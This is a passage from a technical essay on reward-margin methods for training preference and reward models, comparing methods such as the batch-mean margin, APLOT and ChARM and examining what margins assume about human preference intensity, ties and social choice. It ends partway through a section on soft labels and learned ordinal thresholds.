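Training ten reward models takes a lot of compute. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, instead use the mean gap of the current training batch as the margin. They apply it only to pairs whose gap is below the mean, and the others keep the plain loss.

In a batch with gaps of 3, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.75. The push on the third pair rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and on the fourth from 0.73 to 0.85, while the first two are unaffected. This rule uses no information about preference strength, so a winner whose gap is below the mean has to reach the mean whether people find it slightly better or far better than the loser.

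Qin and colleagues trained five base models on six preference datasets, and accuracy was higher with the batch margin in all 30 comparisons. The average gain was 2.1 points for Pythia-410M, the smallest model, and 0.4 points for Llama-7B-chat, the largest. The biggest single gain was 6.3 points on Anthropic's data, but plain-loss accuracy there was 58.9%, almost nine points below that of the next Pythia model, so the plain-loss run may have gone badly. Size doesn't explain the whole pattern, since TinyLlama-1.1B-chat gained 0.5 points on average and the larger Pythia-2.8B gained 1.1. The two models with previous chat training gained least.

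They also tested a margin closer to Llama 2's by having GPT-4 sort part of Anthropic's data into four grades of preference strength. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set. Margins based on estimated preference strength therefore produced gains similar to those from margins unrelated to it, though in different experiments.

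### Larger margins for similar responses

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) reverse Llama 2's rule in *APLOT*, giving the largest margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart. They reason that a reward model trained with the plain loss overfits easy pairs and learns too little from difficult ones.

Their method first computes a cost for matching each winner in a batch with each loser:

cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(winner's reward − loser's reward)).

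The similarity is computed from the model's internal representations of the two texts, and γ = 0.5 worked best. The cost is 0.70 for two texts with a similarity of 0.9 and equal rewards, and falls to 0.17 when the similarity is 0.3 and the rewards differ by 3.

Optimal transport, a method for comparing two distributions, then matches all the winners with all the losers at a low total cost, splitting each winner's weight among several losers where necessary. A winner's margin is the sum of its costs, each multiplied by the weight of the match. As published, the formula gives each winner a total weight of one divided by the batch size, which would make the margins tiny unless the code rescales them.

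More fundamentally, most of the possible matches join a winner with a loser for a different prompt, and training does not determine how rewards for different prompts compare. Two reward models with the same reward gap on every preference pair could therefore produce different margins.

APLOT's reported gains are large for small models. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, it scored 74.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, against 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. On held-out pairs from the training source, APLOT scored 73.8, the plain loss 68.8 and the fixed margin 69.6. Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in the training set-up.

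A closer comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B, trained on about 80,000 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward* (2024). APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's plain-loss model. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, APLOT scored 71.7 and Skywork's model scored 70.1. Li and colleagues also report 94.4 on RewardBench, but for a model that started from Skywork's finished reward model and so had extra training.

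They then trained a chat model by PPO with each kind of reward model. The chat model's average score over nine benchmarks was 55.7 before this training, 56.9 after PPO with Skywork's reward model and 58.6 after PPO with theirs. This is a more relevant test than ranking accuracy, although it covers only one chat model and one comparison.

### A margin from the model's own text probabilities

A reward model built from a language model can keep the ability to assign probabilities to text. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use these probabilities for what they call the Act-Adaptive Margin:

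m = log π(w | x) − log π(l | x).

Here π is the language model inside the reward model. The margin is large when π assigns a much higher probability to the winner's text than to the loser's, and negative when it assigns a higher probability to the loser's. Fang and colleagues interpret the margin as the model's confidence in the label. It has the same form as the gap between DPO's implicit rewards with β set to 1 and no reference model.

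The formula sums the loss over tokens. If each token contributes a loss of 1, a 150-token winner and a 200-token loser give a margin of 50. That is far larger than normal reward gaps, so the implementation presumably averages or rescales the sums. Training also includes the ordinary language-modelling loss, multiplied by 0.01, to keep the text probabilities meaningful.

Fang and colleagues developed the method for judging role-play, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional or real character. They measured its agreement with human labels on how well responses fitted the character's background and how engaging the responses were.

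| Training method | Agreement on background | Agreement on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Act-Adaptive Margin only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With language-modelling loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| With self-training as well | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The claimed improvement of 13 points is for the last row, which combines three changes. The margin alone accounts for 8.5 and 6.4 points. The plain model was also hardly better than guessing on characters absent from its training data, where it agreed with people 50.8% and 52.0% of the time.

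The gains were smaller on general tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Skywork's data scored 87.4 on RewardBench with the plain loss, 88.2 with margins that GPT-4o supplied and 90.5 with the Act-Adaptive Margin. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the scores were 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1 respectively. Within that last average, coding rose from 59.5 to 66.7 but mathematics fell from 85.7 to 75.0.

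### Opposite rules and the plain loss

These methods disagree about which pairs should have the large margins.

| Source of the margin | Pair with a clear winner | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Human label (Llama 2) | Large | Zero |
| Average of ten reward models | Large | Near zero |
| Batch mean | Usually none | The batch's mean gap |
| APLOT | Smaller | Larger |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | Large if the winner's text is much more probable | Near zero if both texts are equally probable |

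Yet all five reportedly improved results, and a fixed margin of 1 also beat the plain loss in most of Li and colleagues' tests. If margins worked by encoding how much better the winner is, reversing the rule should hurt. A simpler explanation is that any positive margin keeps the gradient larger on pairs where the plain loss would give only a small one, which helps a model that hasn't yet learned enough from its data. This fits the size of the gains, which are largest for small models and small datasets, under one point for Llama 2, and, according to Meta, even smaller for Llama 3.

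A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by shuffling the margins, so that each pair receives another pair's margin and the overall distribution stays the same. If accuracy did not fall, the gain would not come from information about preference strength.

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence that a well-trained plain loss is hard to improve on. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on their selected data with eight losses, several intended to widen the gap between rewards.

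| Loss | What it does | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(g) | 93.8 |
| With temperature | Divides the gap by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | Gives more weight to small and negative gaps | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − g) | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | Changes the curve of the loss | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | (g − m)² | 92.3 |
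| Cross-entropy | Scores winners and losers separately | 87.6 |

None of these losses is −log σ(g − m). The hinge loss has zero gradient once the gap reaches m, and the squared error penalises gaps larger than m. Both used a constant m, regardless of preference strength. The result is therefore evidence against requiring the same separation for every pair, but only indirect evidence against graded margins.

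Many of the differences are also small. The training data contained some RewardBench prompts, and when Liu and colleagues removed most of them and retrained with the plain loss, the score rose by 0.5, the same as the gap between the first and fifth losses in the table. The squared-error loss beat the plain loss on safety (93.3 against 92.0) and reasoning (96.7 against 96.1), but finished behind overall because it scored 90.2 against 95.8 on ordinary chat. A benchmark that weighted these categories differently could have changed the order. Still, with good data and a strong base model, there was no reason to choose any of the alternatives over the simpler loss.

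### When a margin feeds back the model's errors

A margin that a model computes can carry that model's mistakes into the next round of training, whereas an annotator's label of preference strength comes from outside the reward model.

A margin based on the scoring models' gap can include a bias towards length, as can one based on a judge's scores. Suppose an unbiased reward model would give a pair a gap of 1, but the scoring models give it 3 because the winner is longer. When a new reward model reaches a gap of 1, the plain loss pushes to widen it with a strength of 0.27, and a margin of 3 raises that strength to 0.88. Averaging ten models removes errors that differ between training runs, but a bias that all ten learned from the same data remains. Wang and colleagues note that pairs with very large gaps may contain simple patterns that teach the model unreliable features, yet their method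 gives these pairs the largest margins.

Repeating the process can also inflate the scale of the margins. When a gap reaches its margin, the loss still pushes it wider with a gradient of magnitude 0.50, so a new model's gaps will tend to exceed the margins unless conflicting labels hold them back. Margins recomputed from that model would then be larger. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing their margins only once.

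The batch mean, by contrast, changes as the model trains. Suppose the mean is 2, a pair's gap is 1, and the mean is treated as a fixed number within each training step. The push on this pair is then 0.73, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. If all the gaps grow fourfold, the push rises to 0.98, while under the plain loss it falls to 0.02. The plain loss pushes less as the gaps grow, and the batch margin prevents this weakening for every pair whose gap is below the mean. Qin and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which limits how far the gaps can grow.

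Wrong labels pose a different problem. When the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one, the pair's gap is negative. The batch rule then adds a margin whenever the mean gap is higher, and APLOT's cost also rises as the reward difference falls. Both methods therefore train the model harder to match the label, even if the label is wrong. The ensemble reduces this pressure when its members' scores contradict the label, so if the label was right, the models' error gets less correction.

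The extra pressure may do little damage in practice, because the loss already pushes on misranked pairs almost as hard as it can. When Li and colleagues added 20% label noise to 20,000 of Skywork's pairs, APLOT averaged 76.2% over three tests, against 72.4% for the plain loss and 74.0% for a fixed margin. Most of the advantage came from one test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on another test APLOT beat the plain loss by only 0.3 points. Random noise is also easier to withstand than a systematic bias, which affects many pairs in the same direction.

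Fang and colleagues ran a loop of this kind in a self-training experiment. They added the reward gap to the Act-Adaptive Margin and used the total to select unlabelled pairs for further training, along with rewritten versions of the lowest-scoring pairs. Starting from 2,250 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. Starting from 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% in two rounds but was back at 61.3% after four. They suspect the model overfitted to noisy data. Because the experiment changes both the training data and the margins, it can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

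Developers can reduce the risk by scoring each pair with models that did not train on it, capping the margins and computing them only once. Using separate models prevents memorised labels from affecting the margin, but the models may still share a bias towards length or familiar phrasing. To find such errors, developers need new human judgements of how much better the winner is, at least for a sample of the pairs with the largest margins.

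## What a margin assumes about human preferences

Without a margin in the loss, a reward gap is measured in log-odds, so a gap of 3 means that 95% of people prefer the winner. A developer who assigns a margin of 3 to "significantly better" converts a label for how strongly people feel into the same unit. This makes sense only if the steps between labels are equal, one unit means the same for every prompt and annotator, a label sets a minimum gap but no maximum, and strength of feeling converts into log-odds at a known rate.

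### Intensity and agreement

Votes measure how many people prefer a response, while labels of preference strength are meant to measure how much they prefer it. If two summaries differ only in a misspelled name, the correct one wins nearly every vote, though few people care much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting a spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Both corrections would win close to 100% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry model would give both the same reward gap.

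Most people can even prefer one response when the other would benefit people more on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that two populations can cast the same votes but differ in how much they benefit on average. In the calculated example below, each person has their own gap between responses A and B and votes by the Bradley–Terry rule.

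| | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Personal gaps | 0.41 towards A for everyone | 1.10 towards A for 80%, 6 towards B for 20% |
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Average personal gap | 0.41 towards A | 0.32 towards B |

A reward model trained on the votes learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of A for both populations, but in the divided population B would do more good on average.

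When a prompt has several responses, the plain loss favours those with broad appeal. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that assumes unlimited votes and a model free to give each response any reward. Under these conditions, training ranks the responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that some people love and others hate. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This also discards the level of agreement, since majorities of 51% and 99% produce the same label.

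Attaching a margin to each vote restores only some of the intensity. When two responses have equal rewards, a vote with margin m pushes the gap towards its side with strength σ(m). This strength is 0.5 for a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows, so at equal rewards no vote can count for more than twice as much as another. Because the loss for a pair has a single minimum, the side with the greater total push at equal rewards ends up with the higher reward. With Llama 2's larger margins, a "slightly better" vote pushes with strength 0.73 and a "significantly better" vote with 0.95. A minority that feels strongly can therefore overrule a mild majority only if the majority is smaller than about 57%. In the divided population above, A would stay ahead even if every vote for B carried the strongest label.

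Some datasets settle such conflicts before training, as the HelpSteer filter does by removing many of the pairs that divide people most.

### A threshold on a noisy gap

Amini and colleagues give the offset a statistical meaning, which applies equally to margins. Suppose an annotator perceives each reward with an independent random error from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. Write R(w) and R(l) for the perceived rewards and g for the true gap. A known property of Gumbel errors gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

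P(R(w) > R(l)) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))) = σ(g).

Requiring the winner to lead by more than m has the same effect as adding m to the loser's reward before the comparison:

P(R(w) − R(l) > m) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l) + m)) = σ(g − m).

The margin loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the perceived gap exceeds m. At a true gap of 2, an annotator would perceive a lead of more than 1 in 73% of cases and a lead of more than 3 in 27%. (The proof in the paper states that the perceived gap has a variance of 1. It is about 3.3, but this doesn't affect the result.)

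On this reading the margin sets a minimum gap but no maximum, because "more than m" includes a lead of any size. If "slightly better" has a margin of 1 and the model's gap is 6, the loss is only 0.007, but training still pushes the gap very slightly wider, even though the annotator did not choose "better" or "significantly better". *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) also treats a "strong" preference as a difference in utility that reaches a threshold, but it treats a "weak" preference as a difference below that threshold. The margin loss does not use the upper limit that a weaker label implies.

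Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticise margins as ad hoc because they are not derived from a model of how annotators choose among the labels. The Gumbel reading answers only part of this criticism. With Llama 2's larger margins and a gap of 1, the probabilities that the winner's lead exceeds the thresholds of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The 27% includes leads of more than 3, so the probability of a lead between 2 and 3, which is what "better" ought to mean, is 27% − 12% = 15%. The margin loss uses the 27%, whereas ordinal thresholds use the 15% because they give each label both a lower and an upper limit.

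In the noise model, the share of votes also determines how many people feel strongly, because the errors always have the same spread, a standard deviation of about 1.8 for the perceived gap. For any evenly split pair, the model predicts that 27% of people perceive a lead of more than 1 for A, 27% perceive one for B, and 46% perceive a smaller difference. Halpern and colleagues note that an even vote can come from a population that is indifferent between two responses or from one split between strong opposing preferences. The noise model predicts neither case, since nobody in the first population perceives a large lead and everybody in the second does.

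The noise model does no better on the misspelled name. If 99% of people choose the clean summary, the gap is 4.60, and the model predicts that 83% of people perceive a lead of more than 3. Hardly anybody would call the difference that large. A developer could therefore use labels of preference strength to test the noise model, but one who converts the labels into margins has assumed that they fit the model.

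### Equal steps and a common unit

Both of Llama 2's sets of margins treat the step from "negligibly" to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "better" to "significantly better". Meta's accuracies for the loss without a margin allow a rough test of this assumption, because if a model's reward gaps are calibrated, the log-odds of its accuracy on a group of pairs indicate the typical gap in that group.

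| Label | Accuracy, plain loss | Log-odds | Step from the label below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 0.18 | |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Better | 66.9% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 1.33 | 0.63 |

The top step is nearly three times the bottom one, and the whole range is 1.15, compared with 3 for the larger margins and 1 for the smaller. This calculation is evidence against equal steps, but it isn't conclusive, because accuracy depends on how well the model predicts people as well as on how much people agree, and each row pools pairs that may differ a lot.

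Equal steps between labels also imply that the labels can be added. If A is "slightly better" than B, and B is "slightly better" than C, then A should be "better" than C. Annotators have no reason to follow this rule, and developers could cheaply test whether they do by collecting labels on all three pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a test that doesn't assume equal steps between labels. They trained a reward model with margins on HelpSteer2, froze it, and fitted cut points that divided its reward gaps into the seven labels from −3 to +3. On 448 held-out pairs, this predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time, with an average error of 2.18 levels. These poor results are probably due more to overfitting than to margins, so they are weak evidence that the gaps contain little information about preference strength. If the pairs had the same mix of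 labels as HelpSteer2 as a whole, always answering "equal" would have come within one level for 55% of them, with an average error below 1.7, and properly fitted cut points shouldn't do worse than a constant answer. Eight passes through the training data may have stretched the gaps on the training pairs so far that cut points fitted to them failed on new pairs.

The assumption of a common unit has an exact form. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ express the same preferences between whole language models only if

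r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b may differ from prompt to prompt, but a must be the same for all of them. A single table of margins therefore assumes that "significantly better" describes the same size of improvement in a joke as in medical advice. Annotators may instead judge each pair by the standards of its prompt, as people do when they call both a bicycle and a car expensive at very different prices. The scale also has a top rating, which limits how large a difference it can express. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and a change of style 0.2, whereas Llama 2's largest margin is only three times its smallest positive one.

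Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Five dollars is five times one dollar, but points on a rating scale don't have such ratios. However, the labellers did not have to pay the amounts they stated. The researchers also propose dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which, as with ratings, can erase real differences in how much labellers care.

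Even a perfect measure of preference intensity would have to be converted into log-odds. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, the conversion rate is a coefficient η. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(η × difference in utility), so η describes how reliably people choose the response they value more. For a difference of 0.3, an η of 3 gives a 71% chance of choosing the better response and an η of 10 gives 95%. If annotators become more careful, η rises, and the same label should have a larger margin even though the preference is no stronger. Meta's results provide little evidence about the right rate, because its two sets of margins differed threefold while overall accuracy differed by 0.1 points.

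### Clear wins and missing ties

The probability σ(g − m) also appears in a much older model. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended Bradley–Terry to comparisons that may end in a tie. They reasoned that a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough will miss a small difference, so a judge declares a winner only when the perceived gap passes a threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the model in terms of rewards. With m as the threshold,

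P(clear win) = σ(g − m), P(clear loss) = σ(−g − m),

and the remaining probability belongs to ties. For two equally good responses, the shares are as follows.

| Threshold m | Clear win | Clear loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 46.2% |
| 1.10 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90.5% |

A constant margin of 1 thus gives exactly the Rao–Kupper loss for clear wins, and it implies that nearly half of all comparisons between equally good responses should end in a tie. Margin training has no term for those ties, which stop the gaps from growing too wide in the Rao–Kupper model. Meta trained on its annotators' unsure choices with a margin of zero, and HelpSteer2 left out the pairs labelled zero.

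Chen and colleagues add the missing term for ties to DPO. The loss for a pair labelled as a win is −log σ(g − m), where g is now the gap between implicit rewards, and the loss for a tied pair is the negative log of the tie probability. They set m to 1.10 by assuming that equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 2, a win widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.29, and a tie narrows it with a gradient of magnitude 0.67.

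They tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation from Chinese, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 of each. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and treated the slightly better version as the winner, performance fell and the model stayed closer to the reference model. When they used a loss for ties instead, adding the same pairs did not reduce performance. The experiment supports treating tied pairs as ties rather than as wins, but it can't show that people's ties follow the Rao–Kupper formula, because the researchers used automatic scores to identify tied translations and an earlier DPO model to identify tied summaries.

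Chen and colleagues also tried Davidson's 1970 model, which handles ties differently and keeps the Bradley–Terry rule that the ratio of wins to losses equals exp(g). The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. With m at 1, a gap of 1.10 gives 4.8 wins for every loss instead of 3.

### How far a margin widens the gap

The effect of leaving out ties can be calculated exactly. Let a share p of raters prefer one response, and let every label, including those of the dissenters, have the same margin m. The average loss is

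−p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−g − m).

It is lowest where the pushes from the two sides balance:

p σ(m − g) = (1 − p) σ(m + g).

Write ρ for the odds p / (1 − p) and x for exp(g). Clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation,

x² − (ρ − 1) exp(m) x − ρ = 0,

and the logarithm of its positive root is the best gap. With m = 0 the root is ρ, which is the Bradley–Terry answer. The table shows the calculated gaps, with the share of people that a Bradley–Terry model would infer from each in brackets.

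| True share preferring the response | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99.4%) |

The margin widens the gap because it strengthens the majority's push more than the minority's. For a 75% majority at a gap of 1.10, both pushes are 0.19 without a margin. A margin of 1 raises the majority's push to 0.36 but the minority's only to 0.22, because the model gets the minority's labels wrong and the loss on them is already steep. As m grows, the best gap approaches m + log(ρ − 1), so a large margin adds almost its full size to the gap.

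Rao and Kupper's model needs a narrower gap for the same votes. Suppose that clear wins outnumber clear losses by three to one and the threshold is 1. The correct gap then solves

σ(g − 1) / σ(−g − 1) = 3,

which gives g = 0.76, with 44% wins, 15% losses and 41% ties. The threshold has already removed many of the close calls, so a smaller difference in quality is enough to produce a ratio of three to one among the rest. Margin training at m = 1 settles at 1.78 instead. At that gap a Bradley–Terry model predicts about six wins per loss, and the Rao–Kupper model predicts almost twelve. Davidson's model would keep the gap at 1.10. None of the three supports widening it.

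The formula also shows how little a margin helps with the misspelled name. Suppose 99% of people prefer the clean summary and every vote is labelled "slightly better", with a margin of 1. The best gap is 5.59, compared with 4.60 without a margin. For a response that 75% of people prefer, with every vote labelled "significantly better" and a margin of 3, the best gap is 3.70. The trivial improvement still gets the larger gap because a positive margin can only add to the gap that agreement produces. Margins separate pairs by intensity most reliably when the pairs have similar levels of agreement.

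Training approaches the gap widths in the table if it runs for long enough and labels on the same or similar pairs conflict. If the labels all agree, the optimal gap is infinite, whatever the margin.

### When the order changes

In the Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, each gap is 1.10, the log of three-to-one odds. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, which corresponds to odds of nine to one, so 90% should prefer A to C.

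With a margin of 1, the best gaps no longer add up. The best gap is 1.78 for each step, which makes 3.56 over two steps, but it is 3.10 for a direct comparison of A and C. No set of rewards can give all three pairs their best gaps. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the loss is lowest when each step is about 1.67 and the direct gap is 3.34, so each step is smaller than its best gap and the direct gap is larger. Giving the direct comparison a stronger label, with a margin of 2, doesn't restore the sum either, because its best gap becomes 4.08 rather than 3.56.

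A margin preserves the order of the rewards if every pair of responses gets the same number of votes, every label has the same margin, and the better of two responses also does better against each of the others. If the better response's reward were lower than or equal to the worse one's, the votes would push it up more strongly, so training could not converge to those rewards.

Uneven comparisons remove that protection. Take the chain from A through B to C, without the direct comparison, and add a fourth response, D, which people have compared only with A. If 92% prefer A to D, the calculated rewards relative to A are:

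| Response | Without a margin | With m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C, compared through B | −2.20 | −3.56 |
| D, compared directly | −2.44 | −3.37 |

Adding a margin moves D above C in the ranking, because the margin adds more in total to two short steps than to one long step. Most language-model data contain no such chains of responses, but features of the text can produce the same effect. If responses with a worked example win 75% of comparisons, and so do responses with a clear summary, a reward model trained with a margin may add the two effects and overrate a response that has both features.

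A reward model whose features are shared across responses can also misorder pairs when it is trained without a margin. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for rewards that are linear in fixed features. For a wide class of convex losses, the best-fitting reward can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it, because the same parameters also have to fit other comparisons. The margin loss with a constant m belongs to this class, so a constant margin doesn't prevent such misordering.

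### Whether comparisons alone are enough

Whitfill and Slocum make the most direct argument for collecting more than choices. They prove that no algorithm trained only on binary comparisons can always pick the most preferred model, however many comparisons it has. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first model answering prompt A better and the second answering prompt B better. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about prompt A and the other about prompt B. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm trained only on those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

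The theorem assumes that people choose consistently, without noise. The main objection is that real choices are noisy and that the noise depends on intensity, because people make more mistakes, or disagree more, when two responses are close. Developers could then recover the size of each difference if they had enough repeated votes and knew how noise relates to intensity. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) acknowledge this argument in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* but give three reasons to doubt it in practice: noise may not indicate intensity consistently, developers would have to know the relationship in advance, and some natural relationships don't give enough information.

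For their third reason, Whitfill and Slocum use a version of Bradley–Terry in which the strength of a response is its utility, not the exponential of its utility. The chance of choosing the first response is u₁ / (u₁ + u₂). Utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the first response 67% of the votes, and so do utilities of 0.02 and 0.01, although the first difference is forty times as large. They add that a frequency can't be estimated from a single vote per pair, though learning from similar pairs partly solves this problem. Their example of the spelling error and the medical advice is harder to answer, because more votes would not distinguish the two.

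Very reliable annotators make the problem worse, because when people nearly always choose the response they value more, a tiny difference in value and a huge one both give almost unanimous votes. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that training achieves. For plain Bradley–Terry rewards without a penalty for leaving the reference model, this ratio grows at least in proportion to η.

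Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also describe a compromise response that comparisons undervalue. In their example, a model can't tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. With utilities chosen here to fit that example, strategy A scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three prompts, and strategy C scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the higher total, 2.6 against 2, but loses two of the three comparisons. They think careful reasoning, with its frequent checking and backtracking, is such a compromise, because it looks needlessly long whenever a direct answer would have been right. Margins wouldn't make C win, because at equal rewards the two comparisons favouring A each contribute a gradient of at least 0.5, while the one favouring C contributes less than 1 however large its margin.

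In Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, information about intensity helped. In the cleanest one, labellers gave choices and payments for three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO on choices did so in 83.3%. In full training runs, training on payments gave the preferred response 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. Weighting each pair by the stated payment widened the difference, to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style.

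Other evidence in the paper is weaker. The squared error in predicting held-out payments was 56% lower after training on payments, but DPO's implicit rewards are in a different unit, so even gaps exactly proportional to the payments could have a large error. Whitfill and Slocum also treat the fact that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model requires logistic noise around each pair's gap, and doesn't restrict how the gaps are distributed across pairs.

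None of these experiments tests a margin. Whitfill and Slocum replaced the logistic loss with the squared difference between the gap and the payment, which penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. Their theorem applies to a margin computed from binary choices alone, such as an ensemble's average gap, but not to one based on annotators' labels of preference strength, which contain information that binary choices lack. The argument is a good reason to collect that information, but not to subtract it from the gap.

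Not every pair needs a label of strength, either. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor. The number of numerical judgements it needs grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. One comparison per annotator can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, but Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two can, under certain assumptions about its structure.

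### The margin as regularisation

A margin can be useful even if it doesn't accurately model how people choose. Afsharrad and colleagues criticise fixed margins, but they include a large-margin loss among their own methods and say that it assumes no particular model of human behaviour. On this view, m is a training setting that developers choose so that the model also ranks new pairs correctly. Developers can also set m according to their priorities, requiring more separation where a mistake would do more harm, as Gimpel and Smith did with their cost function.

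This defence applies when training data is finite. Many gaps may still be too narrow after one pass through the data, as they were in Anthropic's models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. At that point, a margin that would eventually make the gaps too wide may bring them closer to the right width. Amini and colleagues report that their offset helped most when there were few preference pairs, which is consistent with Meta's experience with Llama 3.

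Regularisation is only a partial defence of the margin. Ordinary regularisation, such as a fixed penalty on large weights, matters less as data accumulate, but a margin's effect doesn't fade because it applies to every new pair. Even with unlimited votes, 75% of them for the same response, a margin of 1 produces a gap of 1.78. A developer who justifies the margin as regularisation should therefore reduce it as the dataset grows, and should choose its size on held-out data rather than treating the annotators' labels as units of reward.

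The developer would also need to correct the wider reward gaps before running reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Held-out ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how much correction is needed, because it only measures which response ranks higher. When every vote on a single pair has the same margin m, the majority's choice stays ahead at any value of m, even if the margin turns a 75% preference into an implied 98%.

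## Weights, soft labels and learned thresholds as alternatives to a margin

Developers can use a label such as "much better" without subtracting a margin from the reward gap. They can give a pair with that label more weight in training, set a target for the share of people predicted to prefer the winner, or assign the label a range of reward gaps whose endpoints are learned during training. These methods can produce very different rewards from the same labels.

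### One label, four losses

In this example, an annotator has called the winner of a pair "much better", and g is the reward gap. The last three columns show how strongly each loss pushes towards a wider gap. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

| Use of the label | Loss | Push | g = 0 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 3 | −log σ(g − 3) | σ(3 − g) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
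| Weight of 3 | −3 log σ(g) | 3σ(−g) | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | −0.95 log σ(g) − 0.05 log σ(−g) | 0.95 − σ(g) | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Learned threshold ζ₃, currently 3 | −log σ(g − ζ₃) | σ(ζ₃ − g) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A margin sets a minimum target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, but multiplying the loss by a weight sets no target. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times, so the developer assumes only that the pair matters more than others. Compared with a margin of 3, this weight pushes the rewards apart more strongly when the gap is below about 0.85 and more weakly when it is above.

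A soft label of 0.95 treats one judgement as if 95 of 100 people had chosen the winner. This sets the target reward gap at log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and training narrows any larger gap. Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace the method to Apple's foundation models, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for Llama 2's four preference grades. The corresponding gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so equal steps in probability become unequal steps in reward, with the largest between the top two grades. The gaps implied by Llama 2's accuracies under the plain loss follow the same pattern but are less than half as large.

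Ordinal thresholds divide the possible gaps into ranges. With cut points ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, "slightly better" covers gaps from ζ₁ to ζ₂, "better" covers those from ζ₂ to ζ₃, and "much better" covers everything above ζ₃. The top label has no upper limit, so at any moment its loss is a margin loss with ζ₃ as the margin. The difference appears in the label below it:

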